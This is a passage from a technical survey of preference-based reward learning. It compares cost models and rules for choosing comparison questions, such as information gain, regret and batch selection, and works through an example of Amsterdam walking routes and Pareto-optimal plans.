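*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) compared a Gaussian process with a weighted sum by having ten people teach a robot a variant of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, and the robot had to learn which shots were good from two features, speed and angle. The best shot under a weighted sum is always at an extreme of speed and angle, so a robot using one can never aim for a target in the middle. After 15 answers per model, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74 percent of a person's further choices and the weighted sum 62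 percent. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the weighted sum.

The task suited the Gaussian process, and each person answered only five test questions. In simulations where the true cost was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

The Gaussian process described so far can still predict that an extra crossing improves a route. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tried two ways to build in the fact that less of each feature is better. In the first, the expected costs start from an equally weighted sum of the features instead of from zero. In the second, the program adds comparisons with known answers. It records every route it shows as worse than an imaginary route with the best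 value on every feature, and better than one with the worst value on every feature. For the seven Amsterdam routes, these imaginary routes would be [568, 2] and [1335, 8].

The equally weighted starting point and the imaginary comparisons both helped simulated users with five features find better options. Keeping the starting point throughout eventually made the results worse than having none, so the best combination dropped it after five questions and kept the imaginary comparisons. Neither method guarantees that the cost always moves in the right direction. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) describes a stricter method, which adds artificial observations about the slope of the function at chosen points. According to the paper, a model this flexible may need more answers.

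Zintgraf and colleagues then asked two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam to choose among 75 Pareto-optimal settings for traffic signals, described by 11 features such as delays and queue lengths. One expert stopped after 22 pairwise questions, which took about four minutes, and the other after 20, which took about two and a half. They arrived at different settings, although they agreed when they ranked settings instead of comparing pairs. Their true preferences are unknown, so the disagreement could come from the experts or from the model having too few answers.

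A Gaussian process is also harder to plan with. Metres and crossings add up street by street, so a shortest-path solver can minimize a weighted sum of them directly. A Gaussian process assigns a cost only to a complete route. When Speziali and colleagues used one as a baseline, they first had to compute all seven routes, which took 70 seconds.

### Neural networks

A neural network can also learn its own features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses a network that scores each moment of a robot's motion and adds up the scores. Even this small network has more than 4,000 parameters. A normal distribution over them would need a covariance matrix with over 16 million entries, which the program would have to update after every answer.

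PreferenceEKF, the method it presents, lets the network vary in only 200 directions. It first trains the network on eight answers and saves the parameters at regular intervals. From these snapshots it extracts the main directions in which the parameters moved, and writes the whole network as

parameters = starting point + A × z

where A is a fixed matrix that holds the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers. The posterior is now a normal distribution over z, with a table of 40,000 entries. To update it, the program uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The filter replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at the current estimate, which makes the update a short calculation:

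new estimate of z = old estimate + gain × (answer − predicted probability)

A surprising answer therefore moves the estimate further than an expected one. The gain also depends on how uncertain the estimate still is. Because the posterior already reflects earlier answers, the program doesn't need to process them again.

The main experiments covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. For each task, a formula generated 68 answers, 5 to 15 percent of them deliberately wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted new choices as well as or better than four other ways to represent a network's uncertainty. It took about 12 minutes when it chose its own questions, while the method closest to it in accuracy took 780 minutes. Choosing the questions was little better than picking them at random, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

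With answers from real people, none of the five methods predicted choices well. Those answers came from many people with possibly conflicting preferences, which a single normal distribution represents poorly, so the result doesn't settle how the method would do with one expert. Robots performed about equally well whichever of the five methods learned the cost they were trained on, even though some methods predicted choices better than others. They did about as well as, or slightly worse than, robots trained on the true reward.

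### How many answers each form needs

| Form of cost | Main assumption | Answers used | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic with thresholds (Hüyük and colleagues) | Some aims have priority over others | 1,000 | Formula |
| Quadratic (Krupa and colleagues; El Hasnaouy and colleagues) | Squares and products are enough | 20 to 1,000; 40 when the program chose half of them | Formula |
| Gaussian process (Bıyık and colleagues; Zintgraf and colleagues) | Similar plans have similar costs | 15; 20 to 22 | Ten people; two traffic experts |
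| Neural network (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*) | 200 directions of change are enough | 68 | Formula with some errors |

The tasks were too different for these numbers to show that a Gaussian process needs fewer answers than a quadratic cost. Mini-golf had two features. If each feature has five clearly different levels, two features give 25 kinds of plan and eight give 390,625. This count matters if each answer informs a Gaussian process only about similar plans. Restricting the questions to Pareto-optimal plans removes many of these kinds, but the number still grows quickly with the number of features. A weighted sum of eight features has only seven unknown ratios, and each answer gives information about every plan.

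Sixty-eight answers also do not determine a neural network. They contain at most 68 bits of information, so the network's behavior between the plans it has seen depends mostly on its structure and initial weights. It may work well if these suit the task, but an expert can't easily check whether they do.

With only 15 or 20 answers, a sensible approach is to start with a weighted sum and look for specific places where it fails. The program could ask the walker whether she would walk 80 extra metres to avoid a crossing on a 600-metre route, and then ask the same about a 1,000-metre route. If she says yes to the first and no to the second, and gives the same answers when asked again later, adding one feature for long distances may be enough.

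## Choosing the next comparison

The Amsterdam walker's seven routes make 21 pairs. Each pair has a break-even point, the value of w at which its two routes cost the same. For [603, 5] and [703, 4], it is 100 metres per crossing. Suppose she has already given the two error-free answers from the earlier example, which put w between 162.5 and 225. The program can then predict that she would pick [703, 4] over [603, 5], so asking her would add nothing. The same is true of 19 other pairs. Only [586, 6] and [1335, 2] have a break-even point inside the remaining range, at about 187. If the program picked its third question at random from the 21 pairs, the answer would add nothing 95 percent of the time.

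If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, a question with a predictable answer still has some value as a check, but much less than a well-chosen one. Programs therefore score the candidate pairs of plans and show the expert the pair with the highest score. Finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, so the scores usually account for only the next question.

### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues scored each pair of plans by the *volume* that the expert's answer would remove. In the Bayesian update, the products of prior probability and likelihood for the candidate weights add up to less than 1 before rescaling. The volume removed is 1 minus that sum.

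Let p be the probability that the expert picks plan A, averaged over the current posterior. If she picks A, the total falls to p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If she picks B, it removes p. As Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe the rule, the program maximizes the smaller of the two:

score = min(1 − p, p)

A later version uses the expected volume instead:

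score = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

Both scores are highest when p = ½, meaning the program cannot predict the answer. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward faster this way than with methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories.

However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found in 2019 that the rule can give its highest possible score to a question that provides no information. If the program shows the expert two copies of the same plan, she picks each with probability ½ whatever her weights are, so p = ½ and both scores reach their maximum. Her answer halves the probability of every candidate, which the rule counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling doubles them all again, so the posterior does not change.

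The rule had worked in practice because the search for the best pair of trajectories usually got stuck before reaching this solution. The search still tended to find pairs of nearly identical trajectories, which are hard to compare and not very informative.

### Information gain

The rule that replaced it, and that most recent work still uses, measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. An answer that could go either way with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 90 percent favourite has 0.47 bits. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of w:

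information gain = H(w) − expected H(w after the answer)

There is an easier way to calculate it. The joint uncertainty about w and the answer is the same in whichever order we count it:

H(w) + average H(answer if w is known) = H(answer) + expected H(w after the answer)

Moving one term to each side gives

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer if w is known)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the expert's answer. The second is the expert's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable her answer would still be to someone who knew her weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the program can't predict her choice but she can make it easily. If the two plans are identical, each term is 1 bit and the gain is zero.

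In the earlier example, w is 10, 50, 150 or 300 with equal probability and β is 0.01 per metre. The walker picks [928, 3] over [603, 5] with probability 0.05, 0.10, 0.44 or 0.94, depending on w. The average is 0.38, which has an entropy of 0.96 bits. The four probabilities have entropies of 0.27, 0.45, 0.99 and 0.33 bits, with an average of 0.51. The difference, about 0.45 bits, is how much information the answer is expected to give about w. The table compares this question with four others (the last column can differ by 0.01 because of rounding).

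| Routes shown | Expected volume removed | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Walker's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [603, 5] twice | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [568, 8] and [574, 7] | 0.404 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| [603, 5] and [703, 4] | 0.496 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| [603, 5] and [928, 3] | 0.471 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| [568, 8] and [1335, 2] | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

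Volume removal ranks the pair [603, 5] and [703, 4] slightly above the pair [568, 8] and [1335, 2], although the second pair gives almost five times as much information. The second pair is the most informative of all 21. A pair picked at random gives 0.37 bits on average, less than half as much as the most informative pair.

The best question changes with each answer. After the walker picks [928, 3] over [603, 5], most of the probability is on w = 150 and w = 300. The best pair is then [586, 6] and [1335, 2], which has a break-even point of 187, between those two values, and a gain of 0.66 bits. Asking about [568, 8] and [1335, 2] at this stage would give only 0.40 bits.

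The calculation uses only the sample of weights the program already has, and it takes about as long as calculating the volume. It also works for a neural network if the program can sample from a posterior over networks, as PreferenceEKF does. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove a limit on how much information the program loses by looking only one question ahead. If the program chooses from a finite set of questions and we ignore sampling errors, asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible series gives at least 1 − ε of that series's information. For example, asking three times as many questions gives at least 95 percent of it.

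The second term depends entirely on the choice model. In the logistic model, a question is easy when the two routes' costs are far apart, so the rule tends to select routes that differ a lot. A real walker may find it harder to weigh 767 extra metres against six crossings than to weigh 100 metres against one crossing. If so, the rule would select questions that are harder than the model predicts.

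### Trials of the two rules

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues first compared the two rules in four simulated tasks. Learning was faster with information gain in all four, and the simulated users made far fewer mistakes than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Two random trajectories usually differ enough to be easy to judge, so the improvement over volume removal came in large part from avoiding the hard comparisons that volume removal had introduced.

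They then tested the rules on people. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot tossing an object into baskets, and twelve judged the motions of a Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and an arm. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Participants then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

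After each question, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs they could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs. This difference was significant in the driving and tossing tasks but not in the Fetch robot task.

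At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, each participant saw two trajectories, one optimized for the weights learned with each rule. On average, participants judged that the information-gain trajectory matched their preferences better (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimizing its motion would have taken too long. No participants answered randomly chosen questions, so the study shows that information gain works better than volume removal, but not how much better either rule is than choosing questions at random.

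### Regret

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even if it makes no difference to the plan. After the walker's two error-free answers, one more question could show whether her w is above or below 187, but her best route is [703, 4] either way.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore compare plans rather than weights. They define the regret of a plan P under weights w as a ratio:

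regret(P, w) = cost of P under w / lowest possible cost under w

The program samples many sets of weights and finds the best plan for each. For two sets v and w, with best plans P and Q, the score is

probability of v × probability of w × (regret(P, w) + regret(Q, v))

The program then shows the expert the two plans with the highest score. Given her answers so far, either plan could be best, and choosing the wrong one would greatly increase the cost. With the four equally likely values of w, the walker would see [574, 7] and [928, 3], the best routes for w = 10 and w = 300. The first costs 46 percent more than necessary if w is 300, and the second costs 49 percent more than necessary if w is 10.

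The formula can go wrong because a perfect plan has a regret of 1 instead of 0. After the walker picks [928, 3] over [603, 5], w = 300 has a probability of 0.62. Pairing it with itself scores 0.62² × 2 = 0.77, more than any pair of different candidates, so the program would show her the same route twice. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this. Wilde and colleagues worked with rewards instead of costs in their two driving tasks, and the version they used there doesn't have this problem.

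They compared their rule with information gain over ten questions in three simulated tasks:

- In a driving task with four features, both rules found equally good paths by the end. Regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately.
- In a driving task with more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question and ended with a median error of about 5 percent. With regret, the median and mean errors were close to zero after eight questions.
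- In a task where a robot had to cross a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid, regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the mean error was still about 15 percent after eight. Both rules estimated the 19 weights equally badly.

The last result supports comparing plans, since the robot usually found the right path with the wrong weights. However, each weight in that task concerned one area, and Wilde and colleagues found that doing well on one trip did not predict doing well on another. A mission planner who wants to reuse the weights should therefore have the program calculate regret over several typical missions.

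The regret questions were also easier for the simulated users, who had a 94 percent chance of picking the better path in the first driving task, compared with 84 percent for the information gain questions. The method worked even though its choice model was somewhat wrong. It assumed a fixed 85 percent chance of picking the better path, but the simulated users' accuracy depended on the difference in cost between the paths. Wilde and colleagues did not test the method on people.

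*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies information gain directly to the treatment decision. A clinician compares two possible sets of outcomes for a patient of a given type. From the answers, the program estimates what proportion of each type of patient would have a preferable outcome with the treatment, because this alone determines who should receive it. It selects the question with the highest information gain about that proportion, averaged over the patients it has to decide about. The number of questions is fixed in advance based on how much time clinicians have.

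### Asking in batches

After each answer, the program has to update its sample of weights and search for the next pair while the expert waits. In four simulated tasks, Biyik and colleagues measured average waits of 36 to 146 seconds per question when the program generated each pair of trajectories from scratch. At that rate, an expert answering 15 questions would wait 9 to 37 minutes in total. When the program chose ten questions at a time, the average fell to about three seconds per question.

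Batching explains only part of the difference in speed. The slower method searched all possible motions, whereas the batch methods picked from 500,000 pairs generated in advance. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a program that asks one question at a time would still have to resample the weights and score the candidates after every answer, rather than after every tenth.

A batch made up of the ten highest-scoring questions often contains questions that are nearly the same. Two of the walker's three most informative questions are [568, 8] against [1335, 2] and [574, 7] against [1335, 2]. In the first, she decides whether to walk an extra 767 metres to avoid six crossings, and in the second, an extra 761 metres to avoid five.

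A batch therefore has to be varied as well as informative. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several ways to choose such a batch in 2018. The best, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions and repeatedly finds the two most alike and drops the lower-scoring one, until ten are left.

The later work uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, it gives a batch of two questions the score

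gain₁² × gain₂² × (1 − S²)

where S measures how similar the questions are. It is 1 if the differences in features between the two plans are the same in both questions, and approaches 0 as they move apart. Two identical questions therefore score zero, however informative each would be alone. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix of gains and similarities, and the program adds one question at a time, always choosing the one that raises the determinant most. Biyik and colleagues found that this learned fastest in four of five simulated tasks, while successive elimination was best in the fifth.

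Even a varied batch is less informative than the same number of questions asked one at a time, because the program cannot use the first answer to choose the second question. The walker's question about [574, 7] and [1335, 2] would provide 0.68 bits of information at the start, but only 0.15 bits if she has just picked [568, 8] over [1335, 2]. Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for batches assumes the worst case, in which only one question in each batch is useful. With batches of ten, it therefore allows for ten times as many questions as asking one at a time.

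The actual loss is much smaller. In a simple simulated system, asking questions one at a time took the fewest questions, all the batch methods took more, and random questions took the most. In two of the other tasks, the batch methods learned more per question than asking one at a time, apparently because the one-at-a-time search kept getting stuck on poor pairs of trajectories.

Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions in each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible simulated driving, and about 100 for tossing. Batches suit studies of this size, and also let several people with similar preferences answer at the same time. They help less when an expert will answer only 15 questions, because the program could adapt only once, after a first batch of ten. If the candidate plans already exist and number only a few hundred, scoring every pair takes little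 time, so batching would save little.

### Designing the scenario as well as the plans

All these rules can only choose from a fixed pool of pairs. One solution is to construct the options instead. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tests this on the settings of a controller that steers a one-wheeled robot along a path. Constructing the most informative settings gave the best results in every experiment. Choosing from a pool was sometimes as good but took more computation, and constructing settings at random was consistently worse than choosing from the pool.

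The trip also limits which comparisons a program can offer. Between the same two points in Osdorp-Midden, the walker always has the same 21 pairs to choose from, so the program can test only 21 break-even points. On an invented trip, it could test any value. For example, if w is between 162.5 and 225, it could offer a detour of 194 metres to avoid one crossing, which would split the range roughly in half.

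Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, present a method that designs both the plans and the scenario. For a given scenario, it finds the plans in four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the posterior.
2. Keep a smaller number that differ as much as possible from one another.
3. Compute the best plan for each of these, as if its weights were the true ones.
4. Calculate the information gain of every pair of these plans, and keep the best pair.

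An outer loop searches for the scenario. It tries one, records the information gain of its best pair, and fits a Gaussian process that predicts the gain in scenarios it hasn't tried. The next scenario is the one with the highest value of

predicted gain + κ × uncertainty of the prediction

where κ sets how much the search explores unfamiliar scenarios. After a fixed number of rounds, the program shows the expert the best pair it has found, in the scenario that produced it.

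An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), tested the idea on grid worlds and street maps without human participants. The 2026 experiments covered a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and a delivery robot crossing different kinds of ground. CRED could change the wind, the object positions or the street surfaces, and it learned from ten simulated users in each task. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for deliveries. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and within ten for the table.

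The results were worse or slower when Tung and colleagues removed either part of CRED. They also tried using random scenarios instead of searching for them, and CRED did better than all but one of these versions. The exception was in the delivery task, where random movements in random streets did about as well as CRED. Those movements covered a wider range of features because they did not have to reach the destination, but they were harder for people to understand.

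Twenty-five people then compared three methods, answering six questions per task with each. One baseline used information gain to choose among random movements in random scenarios. The other planned with its current best estimate of the weights and added some random actions. The table gives the medians.

| | CRED | Random movements and scenarios | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true rewards, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
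| Correlation with true rewards, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead over random movements in accuracy on the table task. A correlation of 0.97 after only six answers is impressive. However, the participants were following instructions rather than expressing their own preferences. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, then measured how well each method recovered weights chosen to match those instructions. The instructions didn't specify exact trade-offs, such as how many metres of grass were as bad as one metre of asphalt, so some of the error in the delivery task may come from participants interpreting them differently.

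The method also takes a lot of computation, because for each scenario it tries, it must compute several new plans and compare every pair. That would be a serious drawback where a single plan takes minutes to compute. And an expert may judge an invented situation differently from a real one, particularly if the features leave out something that matters to her.

### Correcting the starting point

Information gain also depends on the probabilities the program starts with. If these come from demonstrations, they can strongly favor wrong conclusions about anything the demonstrator neglected. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The program would infer that distance to people hardly matters, and waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

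In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the prior before the first question. They use one of their earlier methods to detect which features the demonstrations neglected, and a language model to judge which ones are irrelevant to the task. The program keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, treats all possible weights on the neglected ones as equally plausible, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then selects questions by ordinary information gain. Most of these questions are about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

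In simulations with a robot arm, correcting the prior improved the results by an average of 13 percent after five questions and 11 percent after ten. When the detection method wrongly marked a feature as neglected, the program discarded good information and did worse until the answers replaced that information.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature the program was uncertain about and asking them to focus on it. In a study of 12 people who answered ten questions per task, the corrected prior and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The program was given the feature that the demonstrations had neglected instead of having to detect it, so the results show what the method can do when detection is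 perfect.

The simulations suggest that the explanations shouldn't continue for too long. A person who attends only to the distance from people gives no information about how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. When only one feature needed attention, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the program becomes more certain, but have not yet tested when to do so.

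## Pareto-optimal plans as the options offered

Every rule for choosing a question needs a set of candidate plans, and most programs use Pareto-optimal ones. Suppose a program instead offers the Amsterdam walker the dominated eighth route, [650, 6], next to [586, 6]. Both have six crossings, so if she dislikes extra distance at all, she should pick [586, 6] whatever her w is. The program then learns nothing about how she weighs distance against crossings.

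The logistic choice model gives the same result. With β = 0.01 per metre, she picks [586, 6] with probability 0.65 for every w, so the information gain is exactly zero. The gain is slightly above zero if the dominated route is worse on both features. For [650, 7] against [586, 6], with w equally likely to be 10, 50, 150 or 300, it is 0.08 bits, about a tenth of what the best of the 21 pairs provides. This gain depends on the model's assumption that a walker with w = 10 would pick the worse route about a third of the time, and one with w = 300 almost never. People probably make such mistakes less often than the model predicts, which would make the real gain smaller.

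A dominated plan can still be useful in a question if the plan that dominates it isn't the other option. A choice between [650, 6] and [703, 4] shows whether the walker's w is above or below 26.5, which none of the 21 pairs can test directly. But if she picks [650, 6], the program still has to find her a better route. When both options are Pareto-optimal, her answer narrows the range of w and picks out a route that might be best for her.

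### When it is safe to remove dominated plans

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that improving one feature without changing the others always makes a plan better. The Pareto front then contains a best plan for every possible user, so the other plans need not be offered. In their test with the Amsterdam traffic experts, they simulated two hours of rush hour ten times under each of 256 traffic-signal settings and removed the dominated settings. This left 75 settings and reduced the number of possible pairs from 32,640 to 2,775.

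That is a large reduction for 11 features. A setting dominates another only if it is at least as good on all 11, so if the features had been unrelated, more than nine in ten settings would have remained. Delays and queue lengths presumably tend to rise and fall together, which makes some settings bad on nearly every feature.

Zintgraf and colleagues also show only combinations that can occur. The walker would love a route of 568 metres with two crossings, but no such route exists, and seeing it as an option could give her unrealistic expectations and bias her later answers.

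Removing dominated plans is safe as long as the list of features is complete and the better direction is known for each feature. The first condition fails if the eighth route goes through a park that the features leave out, and the second fails if the walker wants the exercise. For some features, such as a car's speed, both too little and too much are bad. The modeller can replace such a feature with the distance from a target value, but only if the target is the same for everyone or the expert can state it. Otherwise, the program shouldn't treat one plan as dominating another if they differ on this feature.

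Suppose the walker picks [650, 6] over [586, 6], and does so again when the program later repeats the question. Her choice gives no information about w, because it is equally unlikely for every w. But it suggests that one of the two conditions has failed, so it makes sense to ask her why she prefers the longer route. A program that shows only Pareto-optimal plans would never observe such a choice. One or two dominated options could therefore be worth including to test the feature list, although they use up questions that could have narrowed the range of possible weights.

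Plans with identical features cause a similar problem. In *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors*, Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty placed a simulated military unit on a map, where it sought high ground and distance from a friendly unit. Beyond a certain point, extra distance had no value, so a large flat area contained many equally good positions. A standard algorithm for finding the front kept only one of them. Military planners see positions in different parts of the map as different options, so the researchers changed the algorithm to also spread its positions over the map, even if some were slightly worse than plans on the front.

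### Three questions for seven routes

For the seven routes in Osdorp-Midden, the best route changes at w = 6, 12, 17, 100, 225 and 407. Each of these values is the break-even point of two neighbouring routes on the front, so the program can test it by offering those two. Three error-free choices are enough to find her best route:

1. The program first offers [603, 5] and [703, 4], which tests w = 100. Four routes remain if she picks the first, and three if she picks the second.
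2. If w is below 100, the program offers [574, 7] and [586, 6], which tests w = 12. If w is above 100, it offers [703, 4] and [928, 3], which tests w = 225.
3. One more choice between neighbours settles it, unless w is between 100 and 225. In that case, the second answer has already identified [703, 4].

A walker with w = 50 would pick [603, 5], then [586, 6], then [603, 5] when the third question compares these two. Doubling the number of routes would add only one question if there are two features and each route is best for some w. With three or more features, the weights no longer lie along a single line, so the program can't simply keep halving the list.

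Errors are likely even with only three questions, because neighbouring routes are often close in cost. With β = 0.01, the logistic model gives this walker only a 22 percent chance of answering all three correctly. Such mistakes tend to add little to the cost of the final route. If she wrongly picks [703, 4] at the start, she will probably end up with that route, whose cost to her is 903 instead of 853. The program could also start with two routes that are further apart, such as [574, 7] and [928, 3]. These test a similar value, 88.5, and she would pick the better one 82 percent of the time instead of 62 percent.

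### Plans that no weights select

Each of the seven routes is the best for some w, but some Pareto fronts include plans that are not the best for any w. If the route with four crossings were 800 metres long instead of 703, it would still be Pareto-optimal, because every shorter route has more crossings and every route with fewer crossings is longer. But it would beat [603, 5] only if w were above 197, and [928, 3] only if w were below 128. No w satisfies both, so a planner that minimizes a weighted sum would never return this route.

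On a graph of metres against crossings, the straight line from [603, 5] to [928, 3] passes through four crossings at 765.5 metres. A four-crossing route is the best for some w if it is shorter than that, but never if it is longer. With more features, the same test uses a flat surface instead of a line. Plans that fail the test lie on a non-convex part of the front.

Pareto-optimal plans that aren't the best for any weights are common. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, give an example of seven plans described by their duration and cost. Five are Pareto-optimal, but only three are the best for some weights. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, give a simple example of a robot that can go between two obstacles or take a longer way round. With a weighted sum of path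 length and closeness to the obstacles, the planner misses many of the intermediate trade-offs, even if it tries more weights.

If the walker's true cost is a weighted sum, she never needs [800, 4], since some other route is always at least as good for her. She may need it if her cost has a different form. For example, a walker who can't manage more than 900 metres and otherwise wants as few crossings as possible would choose [800, 4]. A planner using a weighted sum would never offer her that route, though it could offer one with five crossings or one that is too long.

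### Minimizing the largest term

One remedy is Chebyshev scalarization, or the weighted maximum, which replaces the sum with its largest term:

cost = max(w₁ × feature₁, w₂ × feature₂, …, wₙ × featureₙ)

For the walker, this could be the larger of metres and v × crossings, where v is a new weight. With v = 200, [603, 5] has a cost of 1,000, [800, 4] a cost of 800 and [928, 3] a cost of 928. [800, 4], which no weighted sum could select, is now the best of the seven routes, and it stays the best for any v between 160 and 232.

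The weighted maximum can select every Pareto-optimal plan with positive feature values. Suppose the weights make all the weighted features of such a plan equal, as they are for [800, 4] when v = 200. A plan with a lower cost would need a lower value on every feature, so it would dominate the Pareto-optimal plan, which is impossible. Two plans can tie even when one dominates the other, so Wilde and colleagues add a very small multiple of the sum of all the features to break such ties in favour of the better plan.

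The table shows how many distinct plans each method found across many random sets of weights. The first four rows are from Wilde and colleagues, who used 200 sets per task. The last two are from *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,000.

| Task | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
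| Passing two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Driving near another car | 22 | 29 |
| Roadmap, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Roadmap, closest approach to an obstacle | 6 | 10 |
| Cluttered indoor map, two features | 15 | 69 |
| Cluttered indoor map, three features | 37 | 74 |

Counting plans can exaggerate the difference, because many of the extra plans are similar to ones the weighted sum also finds. Kalavadia and colleagues also measured the share of the space of possible feature values that was dominated by at least one plan found. With three features, this share rose only from 77 to 79 percent, although the number of plans doubled. With two features, it rose from 68 to 77 percent, and the new plans included paths between obstacles that the weighted sum had missed.

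Unlike the weighted sum, the weighted maximum also assumes that only the largest term matters to people, so when length is that term, avoiding a crossing has almost no value. A walker whose true cost is a weighted sum with w = 50 picks [603, 5] from the original seven routes, and a weighted maximum with v = 120 picks the same route. If her next trip offers [1603, 5] and [1703, 1], she would walk the extra 100 metres to avoid four crossings, but the weighted maximum selects the first route because it is shorter. Being able to select any plan on one trip therefore doesn't mean that the learned cost function will work on the next. Wilde and colleagues left learning a weighted maximum from people's choices to future work.

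### Why the weighted maximum is harder to plan with

With a weighted sum, a route planner needs to store only the lowest-cost way to reach each junction. Suppose two partial routes reach the same junction, one with 300 metres and three crossings and the other with 400 metres and two. If w is below 100, the first has the lower cost, whatever comes after it. With a weighted maximum and v = 200, the better one depends on the rest of the trip. If 500 metres and one crossing remain, the totals are [800, 4] and [900, 3], and the first is better. If 100 metres and three crossings remain, the totals are [400, 6] and [500, 5], and the second is better.

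The planner therefore has to keep both partial routes, and the number to keep can grow exponentially. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard on graphs, so no known method is fast in every case. On a 2,000-point map, keeping up to 50 partial routes at each point gave paths within 0.1 percent of the lowest cost. The program took less than half a second on average when it also estimated the distance still to go. For planners that adjust a continuous path instead of choosing among streets, they find that minimizing the weighted maximum isn't fundamentally harder than minimizing the sum.

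Kalavadia and colleagues use the weighted sum to speed up the search on graphs. Their program starts with a reasonable path, then repeatedly cuts out a segment and reconnects the ends with the path that minimizes a weighted sum, using new weights each time. It keeps the new path if the weighted maximum falls, and occasionally if it rises, so that the search doesn't get stuck. This works because a short segment often has a convex front even when the whole trip does not. On large maps with three features, the program was 12 times as fast as an exact search, and the cost of its paths was on average 2.7 percent above the minimum. For a robot arm in a kitchen, it took 2.7 seconds instead of 1,048, with an average error of 1.1 percent.

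A planner can also set limits on some features and minimize another. The shortest route with at most four crossings is [800, 4]. This finds the missing plan without a weighted maximum, but someone has to choose the limits.

### A few plans that represent many

With many streets or several features, a front can contain far more plans than anyone could compare, and each plan may take seconds or minutes to compute. The program therefore needs a small set that includes a good plan for every plausible expert.

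Taking the best plans under a single guess at the weights doesn't produce varied options. Kewley and colleagues planned a military route that was meant to be short, well concealed and close to the route prescribed by the unit's orders. When they weighted these aims equally and ranked the plans, the top 30 were almost identical, and the next meaningfully different route was number 987. When they searched along the Pareto front instead, they got 30 routes with a much wider range of trade-offs.

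Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2009), in *Planning with partial preference models*, proposed choosing the set with the help of whatever is already known about the weights. They score a set of plans by the average cost that the user would pay if she picked the best plan in it for her:

score = average over the possible weights of (lowest cost in the set under those weights)

This measure is called Integrated Convex Preference, and a lower score is better. If the walker's w is equally likely to be 10, 50, 150 or 300, the best sets of routes are:

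| Number of routes | Best set | Score, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [703, 4] | 1,213 |
| 2 | [603, 5], [928, 3] | 1,172 |
| 3 | [603, 5], [703, 4], [928, 3] | 1,159 |
| 7 | All | 1,157 |

Three routes are almost as good as seven. The best single route, [703, 4], isn't part of the best pair, so a program that starts with it and adds the most useful second route gets a slightly worse pair, scoring 1,178.

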